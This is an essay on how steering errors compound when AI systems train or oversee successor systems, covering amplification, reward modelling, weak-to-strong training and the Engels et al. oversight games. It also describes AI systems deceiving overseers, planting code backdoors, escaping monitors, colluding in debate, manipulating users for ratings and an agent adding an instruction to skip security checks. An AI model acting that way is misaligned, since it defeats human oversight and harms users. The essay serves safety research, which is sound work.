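# How errors compound when one steered AI system steers another, and why the process need not settle

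## What it means for one steered system to steer another

Steering an AI system means causing it to act toward a chosen target, by training it, giving it feedback, instructing it or selecting among versions of it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters score a model's answers and training strengthens the behaviour they score highly. But developers have begun to give parts of this job to AI systems, so a system that people have steered then steers another, often more capable, system. Repeating this step creates a chain in which a flaw in an early system can affect every later one.

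A company might want an assistant that answers questions about tax law truthfully and admits when it is unsure. The company's staff train model 1 by scoring its answers. Model 2 is more capable, and its answers are too long and technical for the staff to score in bulk. Model 1 scores them instead, and training pushes model 2 toward the answers that score well. Model 3 is then trained in the same way on model 2's scores. This chain has three links: staff to model 1, model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3. The staff are the original overseer, and their intention (truthful answers that admit uncertainty) is the target.

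Now suppose the busy staff score confident answers slightly too high. Model 1 learns this preference and marks down correct answers that admit some doubt, so model 2 learns to sound surer than it should. A model's steering error is the gap between what it aims at or does and what the staff intended. Because every model in the chain is measured against the staff's intention, model 3 could match model 2's scoring exactly and still have the full error. A link can also add fresh error, which it did not inherit. For instance, model 2 might miss mistakes about foreign tax treaties because of a flaw that came from neither the staff nor model 1.

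Steering error covers more than failures of "intent alignment", a common notion in the literature. Paul Christiano, who developed much of the early theory of such chains, calls a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* gives the example of a machine that has to paint a wall for someone who wants it blue. The machine is intent-aligned if its goal is to paint the wall in whatever colour the user wants, even if it guesses the colour wrong or cannot paint. Steering error includes both having the wrong goal and failing to paint the wall blue. There is good reason to count both in a chain, since a grader passes on its mistakes whether or not it means well.

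### Why anyone would build a chain

The main reason is that people cannot judge the work of much stronger systems directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, make the same point about economic policy and the security of large computer networks, tasks they call "beyond human scale". One could wait to see how a policy turns out, but learning is very slow when feedback takes years. One could instead score something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that trains hard on that score may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

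So the overseer needs help from something that can follow the work, though this helper need not be as capable as the system it judges. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. That assumption leaves room for a capability gap, a difference in ability between the steered system and the one steering it. It is much less clear how wide the gap can be before judgement fails. A chain avoids testing that limit all at once by keeping each gap small. People steer a system only slightly more capable than themselves, that system steers one slightly more capable again, and so on. In the strict form, nested scalable oversight, a trusted weaker model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. But smaller gaps mean more links, and each link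 can introduce new errors.

Another, more mundane reason may matter sooner. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before that output is too difficult for experts to understand. A reviewer who could understand any one of ten thousand code changes would not have time to read them all.

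### Four proposals with this shape

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to several copies of the current model. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together are more capable than the model alone, though slower. In the next step, distillation, the model learns to predict the whole group's answers. The improved model then supplies the copies for the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to model M, and describes the method as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). The links are therefore successive versions of one model, and training data passes along them as questions paired with the group's answers.

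Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Training called that program 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and did the rest of the splitting. Needing so few calls is attractive, but it also means that the overseer directly supplies very little of what the model learns from. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments could not show whether people can split up real, messy questions in this way.

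Recursive reward modelling keeps the user as the judge. In plain reward modelling, a user gives feedback on a system's behaviour, a separate reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the system trains to earn high predicted reward. In the recursive version, agent 1, once trained, helps the user evaluate agent 2, which then helps with agent 3. Each agent therefore influences the next one's reward by helping to evaluate it. The user takes part at every step but does a smaller share of the evaluation each time. Leike and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too much time, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Errors can enter through this division of labour. If no helper examines some aspect of the novel, the next agent may push that aspect in any direction.

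Weak-to-strong training can run without people after the first link in a chain of models. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The chain can be extended by having the larger model label examples for a still larger one, with only labels passing between models. Because each model trains to agree with the one before it, it could reproduce that model's mistakes. The hope is that a capable model has already learned from its initial training text what faithful code or a sound answer looks like, so the labels only have to draw out that knowledge. In their experiments, the larger models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, though they usually fell well short of what they would have achieved with correct labels.

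Another plan is to have each generation of AI research how to steer the next (alignment research). The earlier system passes on findings, such as a training method that appears to work, a test for deception, or a conclusion that some design is safe. This influence is less direct than in the other proposals, because the earlier system may never score or label the later one's outputs. A wrong finding can still shape the later system's training if the people or agents in charge adopt it.

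Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a first case of such research. In April 2026, agents running on the company's Claude models investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem much like the one Burns and colleagues had studied. Two human researchers, in about a week, had recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves with correct answers. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which shows that a finding can score very well on its own measure and still be a poor guide to the next system.

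### How much of this already happens

As formal procedures, these schemes are still mostly proposals. "Scalable oversight" is the usual name for methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, such as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies do not publish everything they do, so undocumented use is possible.

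Other chains are informal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and some of that code goes into building and training later models. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic ran this reviewer over past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third would have been useful, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, described a similar habit there, saying that staff have little choice but to "ask another astra to read/use the outputs of astra 1" (Astra is one of OpenAI's models). This habit arose because there is more to read than people can read, and nobody designed it as an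 oversight protocol.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tried to quantify the trend. The company estimates that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development and at least collaborates on more than 90%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

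For the 26% estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Any bias in Claude's judgement would therefore bias the estimate too. The same method gave a figure below 1% for February, so it is hard to doubt that the share rose, even if its exact level is uncertain. Claude carried out none of the measured work with full autonomy, but human attention is already thin in places. One monitoring system flags around 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

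Outside evidence supports this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) redacts most of its most informative evidence at Anthropic's request. If the estimate is about right, the steps in the chain are following each other more quickly, and people have less time to inspect each one before the next begins.

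None of this is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor without people. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", citing uncertainty about alignment. Anthropic has said that models might prove well enough aligned to find solutions that people have missed, or that the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they build their successors.

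Some flaws outlive the system they began in. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an AI agent that rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters contaminated the test tasks with websites that certify their own identity. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the security check that confirms who runs a site. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on uncontaminated tasks.

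That flaw persisted, but it was one flaw in one system, and there are reasons to hope that errors can shrink. Christiano's agenda relies on systems being corrigible, or disposed to help their overseers find and correct their flaws. Leike and colleagues suggested training agents to look for and counteract the mistakes of others, but in 2018 they still listed the accumulation of errors as an important open question. If one steered system steers another, which steers a third, does a small error at the start shrink, persist or grow?

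## When repeated steering settles and when it does not

The simplest way to answer this is to give every link the same two numbers. The gain, written a, is the factor by which a link multiplies the error it inherits, and b is the link's fresh error. So

next error = a × inherited error + b.

Let the error run from 0, where a system does exactly what the original overseer intended, to 1, where it does nothing the overseer intended. Let a be the factor by which model 1's error carries over to model 2. In the tax example, model 1 had a slight preference for confident answers. Model 2 might keep only half of that preference because of what it learned from its initial training text, so a = 0.5. If model 2 copies the preference exactly, a = 1. If the most confident answers always score best, training may make model 2's preference much stronger than model 1's, so a is above 1.

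Suppose the chain starts with no error at all. After one link the error is b. The next link multiplies this by a and adds b, which gives ab + b, and the one after that gives a²b + ab + b. After n links the error is

eₙ = b(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

Multiply both sides by a, subtract the original line, and everything cancels except the two ends: (a − 1)eₙ = b(aⁿ − 1). Hence

eₙ = b(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1) if a is not 1, and eₙ = nb if a = 1.

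A fresh error of one hundredth per link (b = 0.01) leads to very different places, depending on the gain:

| Links | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.260 |
| 17 | 0.020 | 0.17 | 1.059 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | off the scale |

With a gain of 0.5, the error levels off at 0.02, where halving removes as much error as each link adds. With a gain of 1, all earlier error carries over, and the total reaches 0.20 after 20 links. With a gain of 1.2, the error passes 1 at the 17th link, and the formula no longer applies from there because a system cannot lose more than the whole target.

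If the chain starts with an error of its own, that error adds aⁿ times its size to the error after n links, where a is the gain. Keith Conrad's *The Contraction Mapping Theorem* gives the formula in this general form. The starting error fades along the chain if the gain is below 1. After five links, a starting error of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.003 with a gain of 0.5, but grows to about 0.25 with a gain of 1.2.

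A gain below 1 does not by itself mean a small error. The error settles at b/(1 − a), which is 0.10 for a gain of 0.9 and 1 for a gain of 0.99. The effect of the gain is also hard to see early on. After three links, gains of 0.5, 1 and 1.2 have produced errors of 0.018, 0.030 and 0.036, and few measurements of an AI system's behaviour are precise enough to tell the last two apart.

Other feedback processes have the same threshold. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models an AI system that adds a fixed error to a social network in every period while people's checking removes some of it. The paper proves that the distortion stays bounded only if the combined gain is below 1. Otherwise even a small constant bias grows without limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold of 1 for capability gains. This threshold applies to the ratio of how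 much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research to how fast that research gets harder. Just above the threshold, compounding starts so slowly that it looks like ordinary acceleration.

### A chain can settle in the wrong place

People who ask whether such a process "converges" often conflate three questions. Is there a fixed point, meaning a level of error that a link passes on unchanged? Is it stable, so that nearby levels of error move toward it? Is it close to zero?

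If both the inherited error and the next error lie between 0 and 1, and the next depends continuously on the inherited, then at least one level of error is passed on unchanged. On a graph of the next error against the inherited one, the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal, because the next error cannot be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the next error cannot be above 1. Since the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem, a result in the lecture notes *Contracting maps and fixed point theorems* (2018), extends this to several kinds of error at once.

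The curve does need to be free of jumps. Suppose the error grows by 0.01 per link, and auditors ignore it until it reaches 0.10, then order a complete retraining that resets it to zero. The error keeps climbing and dropping, so the chain has no fixed point. Most developers would still be glad to have this chain, because its error stays small.

The fixed point that must exist may be total loss of the target. If the error in the chain with a gain of 1.2 is capped at 1, then 1 is the only level that a link passes on unchanged, and every other level moves toward it. The chain settles in the mathematical sense, even though the target is lost. Something similar happened in *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which tracked a tracer error through six software frameworks for groups of cooperating language-model agents. In five of them every agent adopted the error, even in some set-ups that had agents in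 reviewer roles. These agents exchanged messages and did not train one another, so the case is only a rough analogue of a steering chain.

Even when a fixed point is exactly where one wants it, a chain may not approach it. If the links add no new error, zero error is a fixed point whatever the gain. But with a gain of 1.2, a starting error of 0.001 grows past 1 in 38 links. Conrad gives another example, the rule that turns x into 1 − x, whose only fixed point is 0.5. Let x be how confident a model sounds, and suppose that each overseer overcorrects, so that a bold model produces an equally timid successor and vice versa. A chain that starts at 0.2 then alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 and never settles at 0.5.

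Mathematicians have worked out all three answers for an image generator that developers retrain repeatedly on a mixture of real pictures and its own output. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with unlimited samples, the best model of its type is a fixed point for any mixture. Its proof that the fixed point is stable requires enough real pictures. If the model type could in principle match the real data exactly, the gain near the fixed point is at most λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the number of generated pictures per real one. One generated picture for every four real ones gives a gain of at most a third. At one for every two, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees stability.

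Bertrand and colleagues bound the error that remains when samples are limited. Their bound has the same form as the linear model: a fresh error multiplied by 1 + ρ + ρ² and so on, plus ρᵗ times the starting error, where ρ is a gain below 1 and t counts the rounds. Their condition is sufficient, but they leave open whether it is necessary. In their experiments, one model of small photographs stayed stable even with as many generated pictures as real ones, but to stay stable on faces, the same type of model needed more than two real pictures for each generated one. The good fixed point lies near the real data because real data enters in every round. The equivalent in a chain of AI systems would be fresh judgement from the original overseer at every link, but a chain is meant to reduce the need for that judgement.

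To hope that a chain will correct itself is to assume that it has a fixed point that is both stable and near zero, which a theorem showing only that a fixed point exists cannot establish. Christiano, in *Corrigibility* (2017), argues that corrigible systems lie in "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes". In the terms used here, a chain that starts close enough to the stable fixed point will move towards it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems would make their successors better aligned and wiser. Redwood is fairly confident that something of the kind exists, but concedes that it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to reach and "whether this is real".

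### What a guarantee would require

The standard guarantee of convergence is a theorem about contractions that Stefan Banach published in 1922. A map f is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two points x and y, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most c times the distance between x and y. If f is a contraction and sends a complete space into itself, then f has exactly one fixed point, and applying f repeatedly from any starting point gives a sequence that converges to it.

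"Complete" means roughly that the space has no holes. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) shows why this matters with the map (1 − x²)/2 on the fractions between 0.3 and 0.6. Repeating the map gives values that approach √2 − 1, which is not a fraction, so the map has no fixed point in that space. The ordinary number scale from 0 to 1 has no holes, so chains meet this condition. The linear model with a gain below 1 meets every condition, with c equal to a. Real chains have difficulty meeting the other conditions, and even a chain that met them all might have a fixed point far from zero.

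Banach's theorem covers one map applied repeatedly, but each link in a chain has a different overseer and learner, and often a different training method. *Understanding the limit sets generated by general iterated function systems* (2023) deals with sequences of different contractions that share one factor below 1, each with its own fixed point. If two chains began with different errors and followed the same sequence of this kind, their errors would still get closer to each other, because every link shrinks the difference between them. But both errors may keep changing from link to link.

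Suppose the gain stays at 0.5, but fresh error alternates between 0.01 and 0.03 because every other link uses a sloppier method. With either method alone, the error would settle, at 0.02 or at 0.06. When the methods alternate, the error ends up switching between about 0.033 and 0.047. *Bridging the Gap between Reactivity, Contraction, and Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents* (2024) proves more generally that alternating maps of this sort lead to a cycle of two unless the two limits coincide.

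Small differences between links need not do much harm. *Contracting maps and fixed point theorems* gives a bound for two contracting maps with the same factor c. If their results differ by at most d, their fixed points differ by at most d/(1 − c). A difference of 0.01 therefore moves the fixed point by at most 0.02 when c is 0.5, but by up to 0.10 when c is 0.9.

A map that changes steadily in one direction is much worse. For example, the gain might stay at 0.5 while the fresh error starts at 0.01 and doubles at each link, perhaps because each system's work is harder to check than the last one's. The total error then runs 0.010, 0.025, 0.053, 0.106, 0.213, 0.427, 0.853, and passes 1 at the eighth link. The chain with a gain of 1.2 and constant fresh error took more than twice as many links to pass 1. The total error grows without bound even though each link halves what it inherits, and it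 stays about a third above the latest fresh error.

The total error can also settle with a gain of 1. If the fresh error halves each time, the total never exceeds 0.02. Whether repeated steering settles therefore depends heavily on whether developers can keep fresh error down as systems become more capable, and nobody knows how much effort that would take. Redwood Research uses the term "tax" for the work needed to keep successors safe to defer to, relative to the work needed to make them more capable. It thinks the tax could be negligible or could be ten times the capability work.

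Banach's theorem also requires the map to send the space into itself. Conrad points out that the cosine function is not a contraction on the whole number line. It is a contraction between 0 and 1, and it sends that interval into itself, so applying it repeatedly from any point there leads to the fixed point near 0.739. A steering process can be a contraction over familiar behaviours and still lead to systems with unfamiliar ones. In the tax example, Model 2 can only answer questions, but Model 5 might also run code, write to clients or change the program that records its scores. Reliably halving errors in written answers does not show that an overseer can reduce errors of these new kinds.

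*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* illustrates this worry with a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. Leaks and drag show up there and are easy to fix, but the builder has to work out from theory what a storm would do to the hull after ten years at sea. Developers likewise test AI systems while the systems have little control over their situation and have spent little time improving themselves. Both conditions gradually change as the systems take over research. According to the essay, better tools for finding and fixing flaws help at the margin, but the gains will probably run out once developers have fixed the visible problems.

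Christiano would dispute how much the change of conditions matters. A system can predict that people want an off switch to work and don't want to be lied to, even without an accurate model of human preferences, and such predictions should get easier as systems get smarter. If so, later links might have lower gains than earlier ones. This seems right for simple preferences, but it is less persuasive for choices that no overseer has yet thought about, which are the source of the shipbuilder's difficulty.

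The last condition is that the same factor below 1 must hold everywhere, since shrinking every distance a little is not enough. Conrad's examples include the map that turns x into √(x² + 1), which brings any two points closer together but has no fixed point. Starting from 0, it gives 1, √2, √3, 2 and so on, because the shrinking weakens as x grows. This cannot happen with a single continuous map on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1, but errors can still persist in a chain whose gains rise toward 1. Suppose the gains are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, following 1 − 1/n² from n = 2, as might happen if each capability gap were slightly wider than the one before. Their product never falls below 1/2, so at least half of any starting error survives indefinitely, as does at least half of every new error. If each link adds an error of 0.01, the total reaches 1 within 200 links.

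The size of c also determines how much one can infer when a chain appears to have settled. Another of Conrad's bounds limits the remaining distance to the fixed point to at most c/(1 − c) times the latest change. If the error has just moved by 0.001, the chain is within 0.001 of the fixed point when c is 0.5, but could still be 0.099 away when c is 0.99. Two successive models that behave almost alike are therefore weak evidence that the drift is over, unless someone has a good estimate of the gain.

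### Random error and constant bias

So far every link has pushed in the same direction, but some errors have no preferred direction. Measuring these requires a scale with a sign, such as positive when a model sounds too sure and negative when it sounds too timid. Suppose each link adds a random error, independent of the others, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of s. With a gain of 1, later systems inherit each error in full, but errors of opposite sign partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so after n links the total variance is ns² and the typical size of the total error is s√n. A constant bias of b per link adds up to nb. After 100 links, the random error is typically 10s, while the bias is 100b.

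A bias can therefore be too small to notice at first and dominate later. If each link adds a bias of 0.01 and a random error of 0.05, the random error is five times the bias after one link. Both reach 0.25 after 25 links, and after 100 links the bias is 1 and the random error is 0.5.

This contrast is sharpest at a gain of exactly 1. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026), which studies successive reasoning steps within one model, derives the noise variance after n steps as s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …), with n terms. At a gain of 0.5, the typical size of the noise settles at about 1.15s. At 1.2, it eventually grows by a fifth per link, just as a bias does, so random error alone can carry a chain away from its target in an unpredictable direction.

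In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error in AI systems is random. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance, which is the random part. They tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The random share of the error grew as a model reasoned longer or took more actions. This is mildly encouraging for a chain with a gain near 1, where random error accumulates more slowly than bias. But they measured only shares of the error within single models, and over enough links even a small bias will outgrow the random error.

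The slow growth also depends on the errors being independent. The systems in one chain may share training text, methods and ancestry, so their errors are likely to lean the same way. If the errors of any two links have a correlation of only 0.1, the typical total after 25 links in the example above is 0.46, nearly double the 0.25 for independent errors. If the correlation is perfect, the noise is a bias whose direction was unknown at the start. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that people cannot easily check, which leads to more undetected, systematic errors when AI systems do the research. It also argues that existing oversight schemes have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

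### What a single number for error leaves out

A model can be overconfident and also miss mistakes about foreign treaties, and each flaw can make the other worse. Suppose each link keeps half of the overconfidence it inherits and half of the tendency to miss mistakes. On its own, each flaw has a safe gain of 0.5. But overconfident graders overlook mistakes, and overlooked mistakes make models more confident. If each unit of one flaw also adds 0.6 units of the other at the next link, equal amounts of both grow by 10% per link, because 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. Burtsev proves the corresponding result for capability, that research groups which are each below the threshold on their own can be above it together when they share their improvements.

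Changing links can make this far worse. Suppose odd-numbered links turn each unit of overconfidence into two units of missed mistakes and wipe out the missed mistakes they inherit, while even-numbered links do the same with the two errors swapped. Two links of the same type in a row would remove all inherited error, but alternating them quadruples any initial overconfidence every two links. Both training methods would therefore get a perfect score if tested in isolation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that whether an error grows over a series of reasoning steps depends on its direction and on the combined effect of all the steps, so a step that enlarges some errors may shrink the one that matters.

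Even with only one kind of error, the gain may depend on how large the error already is. Suppose each link halves any error below 0.3 and doubles any error above it, up to a maximum of 1. An error that starts at 0.29 then shrinks toward zero, while one that starts at 0.31 reaches 1 in two links. An average gain would describe neither case. Thresholds like this are plausible wherever steering relies on cooperation from the system being steered, because a model that reports its own flaws helps its overseers reduce them, but it may stop reporting them once its aims have drifted far enough.

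Sometimes the threshold may be very close to zero, so the measured error just before a break could be tiny. Christiano considers an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. *Corrigibility* says that a slight divergence in those values would make the agent and overseer adversaries and "totally break corrigibility". Christiano thinks agents that care directly about their overseer's wishes would avoid this, and that their failures could be treated as separate events instead of worrying about every small deviation. For failures of that kind, gain and fresh error matter less than the chance that the whole chain avoids a failure, which is the product of each link's chance of avoiding one.

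## The chance that at least one link fails

Later links cannot correct some failures. If model 2 in the tax example has learned to deceive its overseers and nobody notices, its scores for model 3 are worthless, however carefully the staff trained model 1. Suppose each link either holds or fails completely, and links fail independently. If each link has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that every link holds is about 60% for a chain of ten and about 36% for a chain of twenty.

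Economists found similar arithmetic in human organisations. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that firms cannot grow without limit because some of a top manager's intentions are lost at every level of the hierarchy. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of instructions from the head of a firm reach a manager intact and 95% of those reach a worker intact, so 85.5% of the original instructions survive.

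In Williamson's simplest version, every link preserves the same share k. A firm with n levels has n − 1 links, so kⁿ⁻¹ of the top manager's intentions reach the bottom. With k = 0.9, a firm with four levels keeps 73% of them and a firm with eleven keeps 35%.

Williamson expected superiors to lose control even where subordinates share their objectives, and to lose it faster where they do not. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass material along a line. Eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. People who passed on stories this way often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

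He used this to derive a limit on the size of firms. Suppose each manager supervises five people and k is 0.9. Adding a level multiplies the number of production workers by five, but useful output by only 4.5. The total wage bill grows as fast as the workforce, so eventually adding another level costs more than it earns.

But adding levels can also improve control, because each manager then supervises fewer people and has more time for each. A firm with a hundred workers needs three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. Three levels have two links, so if each link preserves 85% of the intent, about 72% reaches the workers. Four levels have three links, so each must preserve more than about 90% to do better. Designers of AI chains face a similar choice between a few difficult links and many easier ones.

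Williamson's shares of intent measure how much of the owner's intent a firm preserves, so a firm with a 73% share reliably does about three quarters of what the owner wanted. This differs from a 73% chance that an all-or-nothing chain holds, since that chain either does everything or fails. Both calculations assume that nothing lost is ever recovered. In the linear error model, Williamson's firm has a gain of 0.9 and a fresh error of 0.1, so its error settles at 1, which is total loss of the target.

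Calvo and Wellisz disputed the model in 1978, arguing that loss of control puts no limit on a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this argument needs brave extra assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation. Calvo and Wellisz's objection is still useful here because it makes the share that survives a link depend on how the overseer checks, which a designer can change.

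### Overseers against evaders

Williamson took the surviving share as given. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance that oversight succeeds depends on the capability gap between AI systems. They modeled oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a typically more capable evader, called the Houdini. Fourteen language models, from a small Llama model to ChatGPT-4o, played both roles against one another.

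The results went into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two ratings matters:

chance that the overseer wins = 1/(1 + 10^(x/400)),

where x is the evader's rating minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. Its chance falls to 24% if the evader leads by 200 points, and to 9% if the evader leads by 400.

In every game, each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an evader. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since the votes may partly reflect what people like rather than general ability.

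Engels and colleagues propose that skill at a game follows general ability along a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some threshold, a model cannot play at all, so a little more general ability makes no difference. Above it, game skill rises in a straight line, whose slope is the number of game points gained per point of general ability. The line goes flat again once a model plays as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. Engels and colleagues tested this on a simple counting game, in which players take turns to add between 1 and 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed both flat stretches, though the results for the weaker models were somewhat untidy.

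The four oversight games gave different slopes. In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who talk and vote to find the one player secretly working against them. Both sides improved roughly in a straight line with general ability, and the villagers improved faster.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges who is right. Engels and colleagues found that on three of their four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On the fourth set, capability mostly made little difference for either judges or debaters. The debaters always opposed each other, however, and the researchers note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

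Backdoor Code is less favourable to oversight. One model plants a hidden flaw in a short program and another audits the program. Overseers began with an advantage, but evaders gained more from each point of general ability because stronger evaders more often produced a flaw that worked at all. Somewhat reassuringly, their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The flaws were also simpler than those in real attacks, and often obvious to a human reader.

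In Wargames, one model plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides who won. Models with more general ability were better monitors, but skill at playing the escaping AI stayed mostly constant. Describing an escape is very different from carrying one out, so this game is the weakest guide to real oversight.

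### How many links to use

Nested scalable oversight replaces one wide capability gap with several narrow ones. Engels and colleagues give each link an equal share of the gap in general ability, calculate the overseer's chance of success at each link, and multiply these chances.

The formula is simplest if both slopes are 1, so that a point of general ability is worth one point in the game to either side. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let D be the final system's rating as an evader minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. D − G is then the evader's lead when two equally capable models play each other. Each of n links adds a gap of G/n, so

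chance that the chain holds = 1/(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))ⁿ.

If the general gap is 500 and the game gap is 300, D − G is −200, so the overseer would lead an equally capable evader by 200 points.

| Links | Evader's lead at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that the chain holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
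| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Going from one link to two nearly triples the chance that any given link holds, but both must now hold, which cancels most of the improvement. Adding more links lowers the chance that the whole chain holds, so the best chain here has two links, and it fails more than 80% of the time. Even if the gap at each link shrank to nothing, an overseer with a 200-point advantage would win only 76% of the time, so each extra link would still have a 24% chance of failing.

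A single link is always best if the game is even or favours the evader. Suppose D = G, so that equally capable models are evenly matched. With one link, the denominator in the formula is 1 + Q, where Q = 10^(G/400). With n links it is (1 + q)ⁿ, where qⁿ = Q. Multiplying out (1 + q)ⁿ gives 1 + qⁿ plus other positive terms, so using more than one link makes the denominator larger and the chance of success smaller. For a gap of 500, the chance is 5.3% with one link, 3.7% with two and 2.1% with three. If the evader leads even at equal ability, that lead lowers the chance of success at every link, so splitting the gap reduces the overall chance even more.

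Longer chains help only when the game clearly favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues prove that, as this advantage becomes very large, the best number of links approaches G/174, where G is the general gap. Failures are then so rare that the chain's risk is roughly the risk at each link times the number of links. Adding links narrows each gap but creates more places to fail, and the two effects balance when each gap is about 174 points. If the overseer has a 1,000-point advantage at equal ability and the general gap is 500, the chance of failure is 5.3% with one link, 2.4% with three and 4.1% with ten.

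In a post about *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team notes that, for a fixed game gap, a wider general gap makes oversight easier. With the game gap D held at 300, widening the general gap G from 500 to 800 raises the best possible chance of successful oversight from 18% to 52%. If the opponent has a bigger lead in general ability but the same lead in the game, the game must favour overseers more. This is why the chance rises, not because a more capable opponent is easier to control.

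For the real games, Engels and colleagues used the slopes they had measured and looked for the best number of links. These are their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Skill as general ability rises | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer improves, evader flat | 51.7% |
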